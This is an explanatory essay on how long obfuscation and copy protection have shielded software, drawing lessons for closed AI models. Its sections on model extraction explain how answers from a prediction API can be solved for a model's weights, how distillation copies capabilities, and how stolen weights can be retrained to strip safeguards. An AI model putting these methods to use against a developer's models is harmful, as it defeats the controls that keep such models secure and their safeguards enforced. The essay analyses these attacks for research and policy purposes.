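# How long complexity and obfuscation have protected software, and what that implies for closed AI models

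## What is protected, from whom, and what counts as broken

Software protection covers techniques that stop buyers and rivals from copying, reading or altering a program. Game publishers use it against piracy and cheating, and other vendors use it to hide cryptographic keys or a valuable algorithm. The practice is decades old, and for many products there is a public record of when someone defeated the protection. Developers of large AI models now face a related problem. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their strongest models but keep the models themselves private. How long have complexity and obfuscation (rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but is harder to understand) kept software secrets? How much of that experience applies to closed AI models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service?

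### Shipped software and served models

Someone who buys a game receives a file and runs it on their own computer. Researchers call a person who attacks software from that position a "man-at-the-end" attacker. In *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research*, De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2023) explain that such an attacker can run the program in an emulator, pause it with a debugger, and inspect and change its internal state. Nothing limits the number of attempts. They conclude that current techniques cannot prevent these attacks altogether, and that attackers with enough time and resources always succeed. A vendor can only delay them, ideally long enough that the attack costs more than it returns.

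A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and the customer sees only its answers. Collberg, Thomborson and Low (1997), in *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations*, the classic catalogue of obfuscation methods, judged this the safest arrangement for ordinary software. A small developer whose rival wants her algorithms is most secure if she runs the program on her own machine and sells access to it, because the rival then has nothing to take apart. Obfuscation, they wrote, "can never completely protect" an application. But slow networks would make a program sold this way perform much worse than a local copy, so they suggested a compromise in which only the valuable part runs on the developer's machine.

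Slow networks are a much smaller obstacle today. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, makes the same case for AI. A developer who serves a model from the cloud can monitor its use, set quotas, ban users who break the rules and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous, but can do very little of this after handing out copies. Copying a served model also takes many queries. Each may look innocent, but they all pass through the developer's systems, whereas the developer can't watch someone using a debugger at home. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) therefore treats copying as a traffic-monitoring problem.

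The contrast has limits. A served model's answers carry information about it, and an intruder or an employee might reach the file that contains the model. Some AI software also ships to users. Shevlane's examples are phone apps and self-driving cars, which may not always have a good connection. Those models are as exposed as any other program on a stranger's machine.

### From source code to binary, and back

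Programmers write source code, a text with meaningful names and explanatory comments. A compiler translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that a processor executes. Compiling discards most of the names and comments, which the processor doesn't need, along with much of the information about what type of data each variable holds. Loops and conditions become jumps between addresses, and optimisation obscures the original structure further (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation*). Vendors often also "strip" the binary, deleting leftover names and debugging information.

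Different source programs can compile to the same binary, so nobody can recover the original text with certainty. A decompiler aims lower. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe the usual sequence: the tool decodes the machine instructions, analyses how data and control move through them, infers types and prints something close to the programming language C. An invented example shows the effect:

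```
if (days_left == 0) lock_program();    // the programmer's version
if (iVar1 == 0) sub_FFB80();           // a decompiler's version
```

Decompiled code keeps the program's logic but replaces the original names with placeholders. *SK2Decompile* (2025) shows function names such as sub_FFB80, and *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) lists variables named uVar1 and data of type "undefined4". An analyst works out what the code means by experiment, for instance by noticing that a function runs just before a "trial expired" message appears. Collberg and colleagues point out that Bob needs only a version of the valuable parts of Alice's program that his programmers can understand, not her original source code.

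Good decompilers are easy to get. Hex-Rays appeared in 2007, and Ghidra, a professional-quality decompiler, became open source in 2019. Language models can now suggest sensible names and tidier code, although Kohli and colleagues warn that the result may be perfectly readable yet behave differently from the original program.

### What obfuscation adds

Obfuscation deliberately hides how a program works, while compiling does so only as a side effect. Collberg and colleagues require an obfuscated program to give the same output as the original wherever the original works, but allow it to be slower or larger. They grade a method by its potency (how much it confuses a human reader), its resilience (how well it withstands an automatic tool) and its cost (how much time and memory it adds). Scattering pointless tests such as "if 5 equals 2" through a program adds some potency but little resilience,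 because the tests clutter the code for a reader but a simple tool can delete them all.

*Renaming* replaces a name like check_licence with a7. It adds no work when the program runs, and no tool can reverse it, because the program no longer contains the old name. The logic is still visible, so renaming slows a reader down but doesn't prevent analysis.

*Scrambled control flow* hides the order in which a program's steps run. It relies mainly on opaque predicates, conditions whose outcome the obfuscator knows in advance but the analyst has to work out. *Deconstructing Obfuscation* (Tkachenko, Suskevic and Adolphi, 2025) discusses a simple one that tests whether the product of two consecutive integers is even. One of the two is always even, so the test always succeeds, and the branch for failure can hold any amount of junk code. An analyst who recognizes the arithmetic can discard that code,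 which is why Collberg and colleagues tie the quality of most control-flow obfuscation to the quality of its predicates. A related method, flattening, cuts a function into blocks and has a central dispatcher choose which one runs next, so the listing no longer shows their order.

To build a *private virtual machine*, the obfuscator invents an instruction set, translates part of the program into it and ships an interpreter with the program. An ordinary decompiler then shows only the interpreter, and the analyst has to work out the invented instruction set before reading the translated code. Collberg and colleagues, who call this table interpretation, rank it among the most effective methods, but also among those that slow a program the most. Each layer usually makes the code about ten times slower, so they reserve it for small or especially sensitive sections.

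*Encrypted strings* hide text that would help an analyst find important code, such as an "invalid serial number" message that leads straight to the licence check. An obfuscator can store such text in scrambled form or replace it with a small function that produces it on demand. Vendors hide whole sections of code in similar ways. But the program has to decrypt the material on the attacker's own machine before using it, and the attacker can collect it then. In Collberg and colleagues' view, encrypting a program's code works only if decryption and execution both happen entirely inside hardware.

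Commercial products usually combine several methods and add anti-tamper code, which makes a program fail or misbehave when someone alters or inspects it. *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection* (Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues, 2026) sorts all these methods by effect into concealment, complication and misdirection (false clues such as decoy functions). Cryptographers have separately studied what obfuscation could hide in principle, but De Sutter and colleagues consider their schemes far from ready for general use.

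### Weights, answers and copies

The secret in an AI model is different, because what makes one model better than another lies mostly in its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines these as all the learnable parameters that a developer derives by training on massive datasets. A toy spam filter that counts links and capital letters might have three weights by this definition, a multiplier for each count and a constant. A large language model has billions, but they still fit in files that someone can copy. Shevlane stresses that such a file is both information and a tool, since anyone with suitable hardware can use it.

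Customers use a closed model through an API, which lets their programs send requests and receive answers. A shop's website, for example, might send a shopper's question to the model and display the reply without the shop or the shopper having a copy of the model's weights.

Model extraction means using those answers to recover the internal numbers or to build a close copy of the model's function. For very simple models the numbers follow from school algebra. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, take a model that reports its confidence *p* for an input **x** as

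*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**x** + β)), which rearranges to ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = **w**·**x** + β.

Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown weights **w** and β. With *d* inputs there are *d* + 1 unknowns, and *d* + 1 answers are almost always enough to solve for them. Three answers would reveal the whole spam filter. No method this simple works on a modern language model. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls complete recovery of the weights impractical for models with billions of parameters, although researchers have recovered parts of them.

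Someone who wants only a model's abilities can use distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. For example, a company might collect a strong model's worked solutions to 100,000 mathematics problems and train a small model on them. The small model, or "student", has its own weights and perhaps a different design, but can solve many of the same problems. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The dispute is over distilling another company's model without permission, which *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, treats separately from authorised distillation.

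A copied model may match the original on ordinary requests but diverge on unusual ones, so how good the copy is depends on which inputs are tested. Tramèr and colleagues measured agreement with the original on inputs like those in the training data and on inputs sampled uniformly from everything the model could accept.

### Three things a developer may want to control

"Keeping control" of a closed model can mean at least three things, and a developer can lose one while keeping the others. Shevlane separates controls on use from controls on modification and reproduction. When comparing models with software, it helps to divide reproduction further into stealing the model's file and matching one of its abilities.

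*Secrecy of weights and design* is broken when a copy of the weights reaches somebody else's computer or a rival's engineers read the training methods. Stolen weights would give an attacker, in RAND's words, "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them", and the developer could not retrieve the copy. The closest equivalent in ordinary software is a leak of source code or of a master key.

A developer loses *exclusive possession of a capability* when another company offers a model that does the same work about as well. The rival may have distilled the original or developed its model independently, and in both cases the original weights can remain secret. The natural measure is the capability lag, the time between a leading model reaching a level of ability and a rival's model matching it. Alice worried about this kind of loss from Bob, who wanted her algorithms for his own product and had little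 use for a pirated copy of hers.

*Enforcement of safeguards and usage rules.* Safeguards are the training, filters and account rules that limit what a model will do for its users. They fail when a user gets forbidden help from the original model, or when a banned customer returns under a false name. The developer still has everything it had before, and can close the account or fix the filter. Most of the historical record on software concerns this kind of protection, because copy protection and anti-cheat systems also exist to make users follow rules, but those systems have to enforce the rules on the user's own machine.

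Losing one kind of control over a model can lead to losing others. Anyone who obtains the weights also gains the capability and can retrain the model to remove its built-in safeguards. Distillation leaves the weights secret, but the developer may no longer be the only one with the capability, and only the copier sets the rules for the copy. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that models made this way would lack safeguards. Anthropic is an interested party, and a student model could in principle learn its teacher's refusals along with its skills, though whoever trains it decides whether it keeps them.

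### Measuring how long a protection lasted

Protection for shipped software is usually measured by its protection lifetime, the time from a product's release to the first working public crack or bypass. A game released on 1 March and cracked on 10 March had a protection lifetime of nine days. *Extended Report on the Obfuscated Integration of Software Protections* (2019) considers protection effective when it saves the vendor more income than it costs. Delay alone can achieve that, so lifetime is a suitable measure.

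De Sutter and colleagues examined 571 papers on obfuscation and its analysis and found no accepted way to measure how strong an obfuscation is. Only seven papers both introduced a technique and tested how an opponent might adapt to it, and only twenty reported experiments with people. The dates when protections were actually broken reflect the work of real opponents, but they are easy to misread.

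A protection may last a long time only because nobody tried to break it. In the 2019 report, the best possible result is that attackers see a protection and give up before starting. From outside, that looks the same as a product nobody wanted to pirate, so popular products are a fairer test.

A subtler error is to leave out products that are still unbroken, which makes protection look weaker than it was. Statisticians call these observations censored, because their end dates aren't known yet. Suppose a publisher released ten games on the same day a year ago. Six were broken, after 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 days, and four are still unbroken. The average for the six broken games is 20 days. The median for all ten is 35 days, halfway between the fifth and sixth breaks, and it won't change even if the other four are broken later, because they have already lasted more than 40 days.

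A competitor who has extracted an algorithm, or a cheat-seller with a working method, has good reason to keep the break private, and Collberg and colleagues noted that theft of an algorithm is hard to detect. The date a break becomes public is therefore the latest date it could have happened, and it may have happened much earlier.

How long a protection lasted depends on what counts as a break. A crack is a changed copy of the program with the protection removed or disabled, and once it exists anyone can pass it on. A bypass leaves the protection in place and feeds it false information, which may require more work from each user and may stop working after an update. Two lists can give different lifetimes for the same game's protection because one counts bypasses and the other counts only cracks.

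For a closed model, a single date would hide even more. Secrecy ends when the weights leak, exclusivity ends when a rival catches up, and enforcement ends, at least for a while, whenever someone finds a working way around the safeguards. These events can happen years apart for the same model, so each needs to be tracked separately.

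## What theory says can be hidden

Release and crack dates show how long a protection held against the people who happened to attack it. Cryptographers have looked for a stronger guarantee, a proof that nobody with realistic computing power could get a program's secrets out of its code. They found that no method can give the strongest version of this guarantee to every program. A weaker version is possible under well-studied assumptions, but so far it takes far too much computation to be practical.

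### The virtual black box

Ideally, a buyer who holds a program's code would learn nothing from it beyond what the program's inputs and outputs reveal. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010, the full version of a 2001 paper) calls such a program a "virtual black box". In the paper's example, Alice has found a fast way to factor large numbers and wants to sell Bob a program that uses it to break a cipher, without revealing the method.

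For the formal definition, take a program to be a circuit *C*, a fixed network of AND, OR and NOT gates. The obfuscator *O* must produce a circuit *O*(*C*) that computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger. An attacker *A* reads the obfuscated code. A simulator *S* knows only the size of *C*, and can choose inputs and see the outputs. For every efficient *A* there must be an efficient *S* such that

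|Pr[*A*(*O*(*C*)) = 1] − Pr[*S*^*C* = 1]| ≤ ε(|*C*|)

Here *S*^*C* means that *S* can query *C*, and ε is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the program grows. *A* and *S* each output a single bit. So if *A* can answer a yes-or-no question about the program by reading the code, *S* must answer it almost as often just by using the program.

Barak and colleagues chose this weak one-bit condition because ruling it out also rules out every stronger one. A more ambitious definition would fail immediately, because someone who holds *O*(*C*) can always hand over a working copy of the program, namely *O*(*C*) itself, while someone limited to queries often can't produce one. Even a perfect black box could therefore protect only what is inside the program, and would not prevent anyone who holds it from copying it whole.

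### A program that recognises itself

The proof uses a program with two modes and two secret random strings, α and β, each *k* bits long:

```
F(0, x):  return β if x = α, otherwise return 0
F(1, P):  run the program P on α; return 1 if it gives β, otherwise 0
```

A decoy program, G, has the same second mode as F, but its first mode always returns 0. Suppose someone can only send queries and wants to know whether the program is F or G. F's first mode also returns 0 unless they guess α. In both programs, the second mode returns 0 unless they submit a program that turns α into β, which again takes a lucky guess. With *k* = 128, a trillion guesses at α would succeed with a probability of about 3 in 10²⁷.

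Someone who holds the code can tell F from G much more easily. They split the program into its two modes and give the first to the second as input. F returns 1, because its first mode does turn α into β, and G returns 0, except in the rare case where β is all zeros. They don't need to understand the code. Queries would almost never reveal this one bit of information, whether the program is F or G, but no obfuscation can hide it from someone with the code, because the obfuscated program must still behave like the original and the second mode tests only behaviour.

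This version works for programs that accept inputs of any length, with a time limit on the second mode in case P never stops. A circuit accepts only inputs of a fixed size, and the obfuscated first mode may be too big to fit. Barak and colleagues solve this with a program that outputs the bits of α in encrypted form and computes single gates on encrypted bits. The holder can then run their own copy of the first mode on the encrypted α, gate by gate, without seeing α. If the result is an encryption of β, the program releases α.

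"On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" constructs a family of programs that cannot be obfuscated. Anyone who has a program that computes the same function as one in the family can quickly reconstruct the original's entire source code, but someone who can only choose inputs and see the outputs learns essentially nothing about that code. An obfuscator with unlimited computing time would still fail on this family, and so would one allowed rare mistakes. The paper also constructs encryption and signature schemes in which any program that encrypts or signs gives away the secret key.

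Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and no real licence check tests whether it has been given its own code as input. The theorem leaves open whether somebody could hide the workings of a particular game or media player, but it rules out a general-purpose tool that a vendor could apply to any program with a guarantee that its workings stay hidden. If factoring is hard, restricting the tool to simple programs doesn't help, because the counterexample fits into shallow circuits of threshold units, which are close relatives of small neural networks. So a model that ships inside a phone app isn't exempt just because it is a neural network.

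The theorem that obfuscation can't turn every program into a black box doesn't apply to a model behind an API. The proof requires an attacker who can feed the program's own code back into it, and customers never receive that code. Keeping the program on a server gives the developer a black box as long as nobody breaks into the server.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, which cryptographers call indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. Take two circuits *C*₀ and *C*₁ of the same size that give the same output on every input. For every efficient attacker *A*, the obfuscator must satisfy

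|Pr[*A*(iO(*C*₀)) = 1] − Pr[*A*(iO(*C*₁)) = 1]| ≤ ε(λ)

where λ is the security parameter, a number that the user raises for more protection. For example, one programmer might compute (*x* + 1)² and another *x*² + 2*x* + 1. After obfuscation (and some padding to make the sizes equal), no feasible test can tell which of the two formulas went in.

Indistinguishability obfuscation doesn't guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard for Low-T-Depth Quantum Circuits* (2025) describes a known but impractically slow method that satisfies the definition perfectly. The method searches all circuits no larger than the original and outputs the first of the smallest ones that compute the same function, so equivalent programs give identical results. But that output may well be the tidiest possible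 version of the program, which is not what a vendor wants from obfuscation.

Still, iO hides anything that some equivalent program of the same size would hide. Suppose another program of that size does the same job as the vendor's and keeps a decryption key hidden. Obfuscating it can't expose the key, since anyone who had the program could have run the obfuscator themselves. And nobody can tell the result from an obfuscation of the vendor's own program, so the vendor's obfuscated program must hide the key too. But the vendor usually doesn't know whether such an equivalent exists.

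For years it was unclear whether efficient iO was possible at all. Each proposed construction needed a new hardness assumption made up for the purpose, and other researchers broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, built it for all circuits of polynomial size from four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other reasons:

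- A version of the Diffie–Hellman problem is hard in two linked algebraic groups. The attacker has to tell a specially related triple of group elements from an unrelated one.
- Linear equations modulo a prime look random once every answer contains a small error ("learning with errors").
- They also look random when only a few answers contain errors, but those errors can be of any size ("learning parity with noise", over large fields).
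- There is a generator that stretches a short random string into a longer random-looking one, although each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits.

Earlier work had reduced the problem to building one part, a generator whose output is a quadratic function of the private portion of its seed. Jain and colleagues built this generator from the third assumption. Errors are rare under that assumption, so a short list of corrections computed in advance is enough to repair the result.

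Their theorem guarantees that an efficient obfuscator exists if all four problems resist even attackers with "subexponential" running time, a stronger assumption than cryptographers usually make. A large quantum computer would break the first assumption. "Efficient" means only that obfuscation increases a program's size polynomially. An obfuscator that raised the size to the tenth power would qualify, though it would turn 1,000 gates into 10³⁰.

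### What it costs

When the result came out, Schneier on Security's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) called it amazing as theory but "not even remotely close to being practical", with simple calculations taking days. Machina iO, a team supported by the Ethereum Foundation, has since tried to write working code. According to the podcast newsletter Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit, whose function fits in a table with sixteen rows, can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file.

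Even those figures probably make the technology look better than it is. Suegami (2025) wrote in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop* that the team's prototype encrypted a built-in key instead of the whole circuit, lacked the step that turns its weaker form of obfuscation into full iO, and used parameters that might provide less security than assumed.

The team's paper on the method, *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025; last revised June 2026), still describes iO as "far from practical". The team replaced one notoriously slow stage with matrix multiplications, which they estimate makes it at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. But the other stages are so slow that this one accounts for less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the estimated time to run an obfuscated program. If the improved stage took a billionth of a second, the whole run would take over 10²⁴ seconds, or about 30 million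 billion years.

Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, designed a signature scheme that needs iO for its security, but they implemented it without the obfuscation because the overhead was too large. This was true even with the best known method, in which the size of the obfuscated circuit grows only slightly faster than linearly with the size of the original.

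Nobody has shown that the overhead must stay this high. *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Lu, Mazor and colleagues, 2026) proves that some overhead is unavoidable under a very mild assumption, a slightly stronger form of P ≠ NP. For a circuit of *s* gates, the minimum overhead is on the order of *s*/log *s* gates. That is about 50,000 extra gates for a circuit of a million, up to a constant factor, which leaves plenty of room for a practical scheme. But the Machina iO team's plans are modest. Its 2026 roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, aims for 64 bits or more and lists the project as 10% complete.

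Trusted hardware can provide a strong guarantee with less computation. *HOP* (Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues, 2017) uses a secure processor to achieve a form of black-box security that software alone can't provide in general. The vendor then has to trust that nobody will open up the chip. For now, a company that ships software or a model to customers has to choose between such hardware and obfuscation that has no proof of security.

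### Functions that give themselves away

Even perfect obfuscation couldn't protect a function that people can work out from its answers. Barak and colleagues note that such functions are trivially easy to obfuscate, because anyone can learn the function by querying it and then publish the result. The published version reveals no more than the queries did, since the queries already revealed the whole function.

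Take a courier whose website quotes prices by a secret linear rule, *a* × weight + *b* × distance + *c* × volume. A competitor requests three quotes:

| Weight | Distance | Volume | Quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

Adding the quotes gives 2(*a* + *b* + *c*) = 18, so the coefficients sum to 9. Subtracting each quote from 9 gives *c* = 2, *a* = 4 and *b* = 3, and the competitor can now predict every price under this rule. As with the toy spam filter, *n* exact answers fix *n* unknown coefficients if the questions are independent. Asking about weight 2 and distance 2 would have added no information, because the answer has to be 14. With fewer than *n* independent answers, infinitely many rules still fit.

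It makes no difference whether the courier ships the calculator in an app or runs it on a server. A server can limit the number of quotes, but a limit that lets honest customers through will hardly stop someone who needs three. Small random errors in the quotes wouldn't help for long either, since they average out over more queries. (Learning with errors is hard because its equations use remainders modulo a prime, where small errors don't average out so conveniently.)

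At the other extreme are pseudorandom functions, which cryptographers design so that even a very long list of answers doesn't help predict the next one. A large language model fits neither case. Its answers depend on its weights through many nonlinear layers, so each answer gives a complicated equation in billions of unknowns instead of a linear one. Some of the weights can't be determined even in principle, because swapping two internal units together with their connections leaves every answer the same.

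Text also reveals little per query. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each contains 1.6 trillion bits. If its API returns only text, and each token (a word or part of a word) comes from a vocabulary of 100,000, a token carries at most about 17 bits. Recovering arbitrary weights would therefore take roughly 100 billion tokens, even with a perfect method for decoding the weights from the text, which nobody has.

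This is less reassuring for developers than it sounds, because the calculation concerns exact recovery of the weights, which distillation doesn't require. Language models are also useful because their answers follow patterns that carry over from one question to the next, and a student model can learn those patterns. No theorem establishes how many answers a good imitation requires, so the number has to be found by experiment.

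### Kerckhoffs's principle and the case for delay

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued, in an essay on military ciphers, that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system except the key. Cryptographers still follow this rule. Designs leak and are expensive to replace, whereas an army can change a key overnight. A public design also lets outsiders find its flaws before an enemy does.

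The rule is hard to follow in shipped software. A program that decrypts a film without outside help must contain the key, and obfuscation is meant to hide that key inside the program's design. Barak and colleagues recount that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman suggested obfuscation might also make public-key encryption possible, by compiling an encryption program and its key into incomprehensible machine code. The public-key systems that people adopted relied on hard mathematical problems instead.

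Defenders of obfuscation reply that Kerckhoffs's standard is the wrong one for a commercial product, which needs protection only for as long as breaking it would be profitable. A game publisher, for instance, may earn much of its money in the first weeks after release. This is a fair reply, and the impossibility theorem doesn't refute it, because the theorem concerns guarantees rather than how long an analyst needs to break the protection.

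But the argument for delay has weaknesses too. We expect a cipher to be hard to break because it rests on a problem that many people have tried and failed to solve. For a commercial obfuscator, the only evidence is usually the record of past attacks, which may not predict how long the next analyst or tool will take. And while the first person to break a program may need months, everyone who downloads the resulting crack needs only minutes.

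A closed model fits Kerckhoffs's rule better. Its developer could publish the architecture and still keep the weights on a server, protected by passwords and encryption keys that are easy to change. But the weights make a poor key, because replacing them means training another model, and every answer depends on them. Safeguards fit the rule only partly. A filter that works only while users don't know its rules gives temporary protection, much as obfuscation does, but the developer can repair it on the server without waiting for customers to install an update.

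## Counts of how long copy protection lasted on arcade games, PC games and discs

Arcade machines, PC games and film discs provide some of the oldest records of how long copy protection lasted. Crackers broke the protection on many PC games by the day of release, while one arcade system held off commercial pirates for about six years. The published counts measure different things, and the largest isn't really about attackers.

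### Arcade machines

MAME, the Multiple Arcade Machine Emulator, is a volunteer project whose software lets an ordinary computer run the original code of old arcade games. *Technological Protection Measures and Digital Preservation* (Erickson and Rodriguez Perez, 2024) uses MAME's records to measure how much copy protection delays preservation. The sample contained 3,783 arcade machines dating back to 1979, and on 712 of them volunteers had to circumvent protection before they could preserve the game. This added an average of 10.6 months per game, or about 628 years in all.

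TorrentFreak's *MAME Devs Spent 628 Years Cracking Protection on 712 Retro Games* quotes these results, but its headline is misleading because nobody timed the cracking. The method is described in *Evidence on Technological Protection Measures*, a project page from CREATe, the University of Glasgow's copyright research centre. The team combined MAME's game files with its developers' wiki and a volunteer database, searched for machines on which developers had met protection, and tested whether those machines took longer to preserve. The 10.6 months are therefore extra waiting time, and a volunteer may have spent most of them on another machine. The waits also overlapped, since they total 628 years and MAME was first released in 1997.

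The figure also doesn't estimate how long a motivated attacker would need. TorrentFreak compares it with the average of 68 days for Denuvo, a modern protection for PC games, but those 68 days start when a game is new and many people want a free copy. MAME's volunteers often started years or decades after release. For example, Atari put its Slapstic chip into games such as *Marble Madness* (1984) so that arcade owners couldn't convert a board to a new game without buying the official kit. Aaron Giles, a MAME developer, worked out how the chip functioned in 1998, so the protection lasted 14 years from the game's release but only about one year from the start of MAME.

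The sample may also understate the delay. TorrentFreak describes the 3,783 machines as ones that MAME already emulates, so the sample would exclude any protection that nobody has overcome yet.

Some protection becomes harder to deal with as it ages. Sega used Hitachi chips that needed a battery, and the game stopped working when the battery died. Several people worked on the problem over years before Eduardo Cruz published, in 2018, a way to restore one of these chips. *After CDSMD* (Erickson, 2026) reports that some makers of old protections have gone out of business and that their keys are lost. For some media, nobody still has the expertise to circumvent the protection, even where the law allows it.

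Capcom's arcade boards are better evidence about motivated attackers, because pirates made money by selling unlicensed copies, or bootlegs. In *Preserving arcade games*, a 2014 conference talk, Albertini recounts that pirates completely broke Capcom's first system, CPS1, and that bootlegs of its hit *Street Fighter II* were common. Its successor, CPS2, appeared in 1993 with encrypted game code, and nobody got past the encryption for six years. Albertini, who later helped to break it, found no CPS2 bootlegs from that period. Pirates resorted to converting a home-console version of one game into an arcade machine.

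The first success came in November 1999, when a hobbyist known as Razoola got a modified CPS2 game to run. Over the following year he found several mistakes by Capcom that let him make the board decrypt its own code and output it. This let hobbyists emulate the first CPS2 game in January 2001 without anyone outside Capcom understanding the cipher. Other hobbyists worked out the cipher only after 2005.

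### PC games

Copy protection on PC games rarely lasted nearly as long. Grimshaw (2010), in *How many days is a PC Game Pirate free?*, counted the days from a game's release until people could download a working pirated copy. Crackers had broken 63% of the games in his data on or before release day, 84% by the day after release and 92% by the second day after.

Grimshaw doesn't give the number of games behind these figures, the years they cover or how he chose them, and he says he would have liked more data. The three percentages would fit a sample as small as 38 games, with 24, 32 and 35 of them broken. He also worked for WarFace, a company with its own protection products, so he had a reason to make competing products look weak.

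Cumulative percentages hide how dangerous each day was for the games that had survived until then. For that we need the daily risk, the share of still-protected games that crackers break on a given day. For every 100 games, Grimshaw's figures give:

| Period | Still protected at the start | Broken | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to and including release day | 100 | 63 | 63% |
| First day after release | 37 | 21 | 57% |
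| Second day after release | 16 | 8 | 50% |

Only 8% of games were cracked on the second day, but that was half of the 16% still uncracked, so the low figure is not in itself evidence of a slowdown. The risk to a surviving game did drop from 63% to 50%, but that decline may be due to chance. In a sample of 38, the 50% would mean three games out of six, which is compatible with a true risk of anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

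Suppose half of the remaining games had continued to fall every day. Then only about one game in 3,200 would have lasted through day ten, and a game that lasted more than a year would be practically impossible. Yet Grimshaw lists five that lasted ten days or more:

| Game | Protection | Days |
|---|---|---|
| *Splinter Cell: Chaos Theory* | StarForce 3 | 422 |
| *Alone in the Dark* (2008) | SecuROM 7 with online activation | 55 |
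| *The Settlers 7* | Ubisoft's own system | 34 |
| *The Chronicles of Riddick: Assault on Dark Athena* | Tages and Solidshield | 26 |
| *BioShock* | SecuROM 7 with online activation and a serial number | 10 |

StarForce and SecuROM were commercial products that many publishers used. Grimshaw compiled the list from memory and asked readers to suggest others, so we can't use it to estimate how common such games were. But it suggests that games differed widely in how hard they were to crack, or in how many people tried.

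When a group of games includes both easy and hard targets, the average risk of being cracked falls over time among those that remain, even if no single game gets safer. If 50 games have a daily risk of 90% and another 50 have a daily risk of 10%, half of the 100 will be cracked on the first day. Of the 50 survivors, 45 belong to the harder group, so only nine, or 18%, will be cracked on the second day. A publisher whose game has survived a week can therefore infer that it was probably hard to crack from the start.

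Long-lived exceptions also distort averages. Suppose that, of the eight games in every 100 that survived the second day, seven lasted five days and one lasted 422. Counting games broken before release as zero, the average lifetime for all 100 is 4.9 days. Without the 422-day game, it is 0.7 days. The median is release day in both cases, which makes it a better guide than the 4.9-day average for a publisher planning its next game.

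Two expansions for *The Sims 2* could be completely bypassed with what Grimshaw calls a workaround, but he knew of no crack for either. He suspects cracking groups never got around to them or forgot. For *Command & Conquer 4*, someone posted a bypass three days after release, and Grimshaw recalls, without being sure, that a crack followed about ten days later. A table that listed only cracks would greatly overstate how long the protection on all three lasted.

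### One secret for a whole catalogue

A game publisher can change its protection from one title to the next. Film studios have less freedom because players already sold must be able to play discs released later. All the players and discs therefore have to use one system of shared secrets, and an attacker who extracts the right secret from one disc or player can unlock many other discs.

The Content Scramble System (CSS), the film studios' encryption for DVDs, lasted about two and a half years. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), a federal court in New York found that the studios adopted CSS in 1996 and began selling DVDs in early 1997. In late September 1999 Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people he had met online reverse engineered a licensed player, discovered the algorithm and keys, and used them to write DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. The studios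 knew by October that DeCSS was online.

Hundreds of manufacturers held licences to build CSS into their products, under strict security rules, but reverse-engineering one player was enough to break it. DeCSS could decrypt discs that the studios had already sold, and new ones too, because the studios kept using CSS. The court banned the defendants from offering DeCSS, applying the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law that prohibits distributing tools for circumventing copy protection. By then, the operators of hundreds of other sites claimed to have the program. DVDs still sold well. Around the time of the trial, the studios were issuing more than 40 new titles a month, and DVDs brought in about 35% of Warner Brothers' home-video revenue.

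The industry wanted copy protection for the next generation of discs, HD DVD and Blu-ray, that could recover from a break. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) described the resulting system, AACS, in a series of blog posts. Each player holds secret device keys, from which it calculates processing keys. A processing key unlocks the disc's title key, and the title key decrypts the film. A stolen title key opens only one film, whereas stolen device keys open every disc the player can play. If the licensing body learns which player leaked its keys, it can revoke them, and disc makers then encrypt new discs so that those keys can't decrypt them.

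Attackers began to extract title keys around the end of 2006, less than a year after the first HD DVD players went on sale. In February 2007 a forum member called Arnezami extracted a processing key from a player program. Such a key would normally open one disc or a few, but this one apparently opened every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc on the market because of a quirk in how the licensors had selected processing keys for the first discs. *AACS and Processing Key* (Metzger, 2007) quotes a message from the cryptographer Hal Finney, who pointed out that a processing key also reveals little about which player it came from. The licensing body might therefore not know what to revoke, though in this case it did because the attackers had worked in the open.

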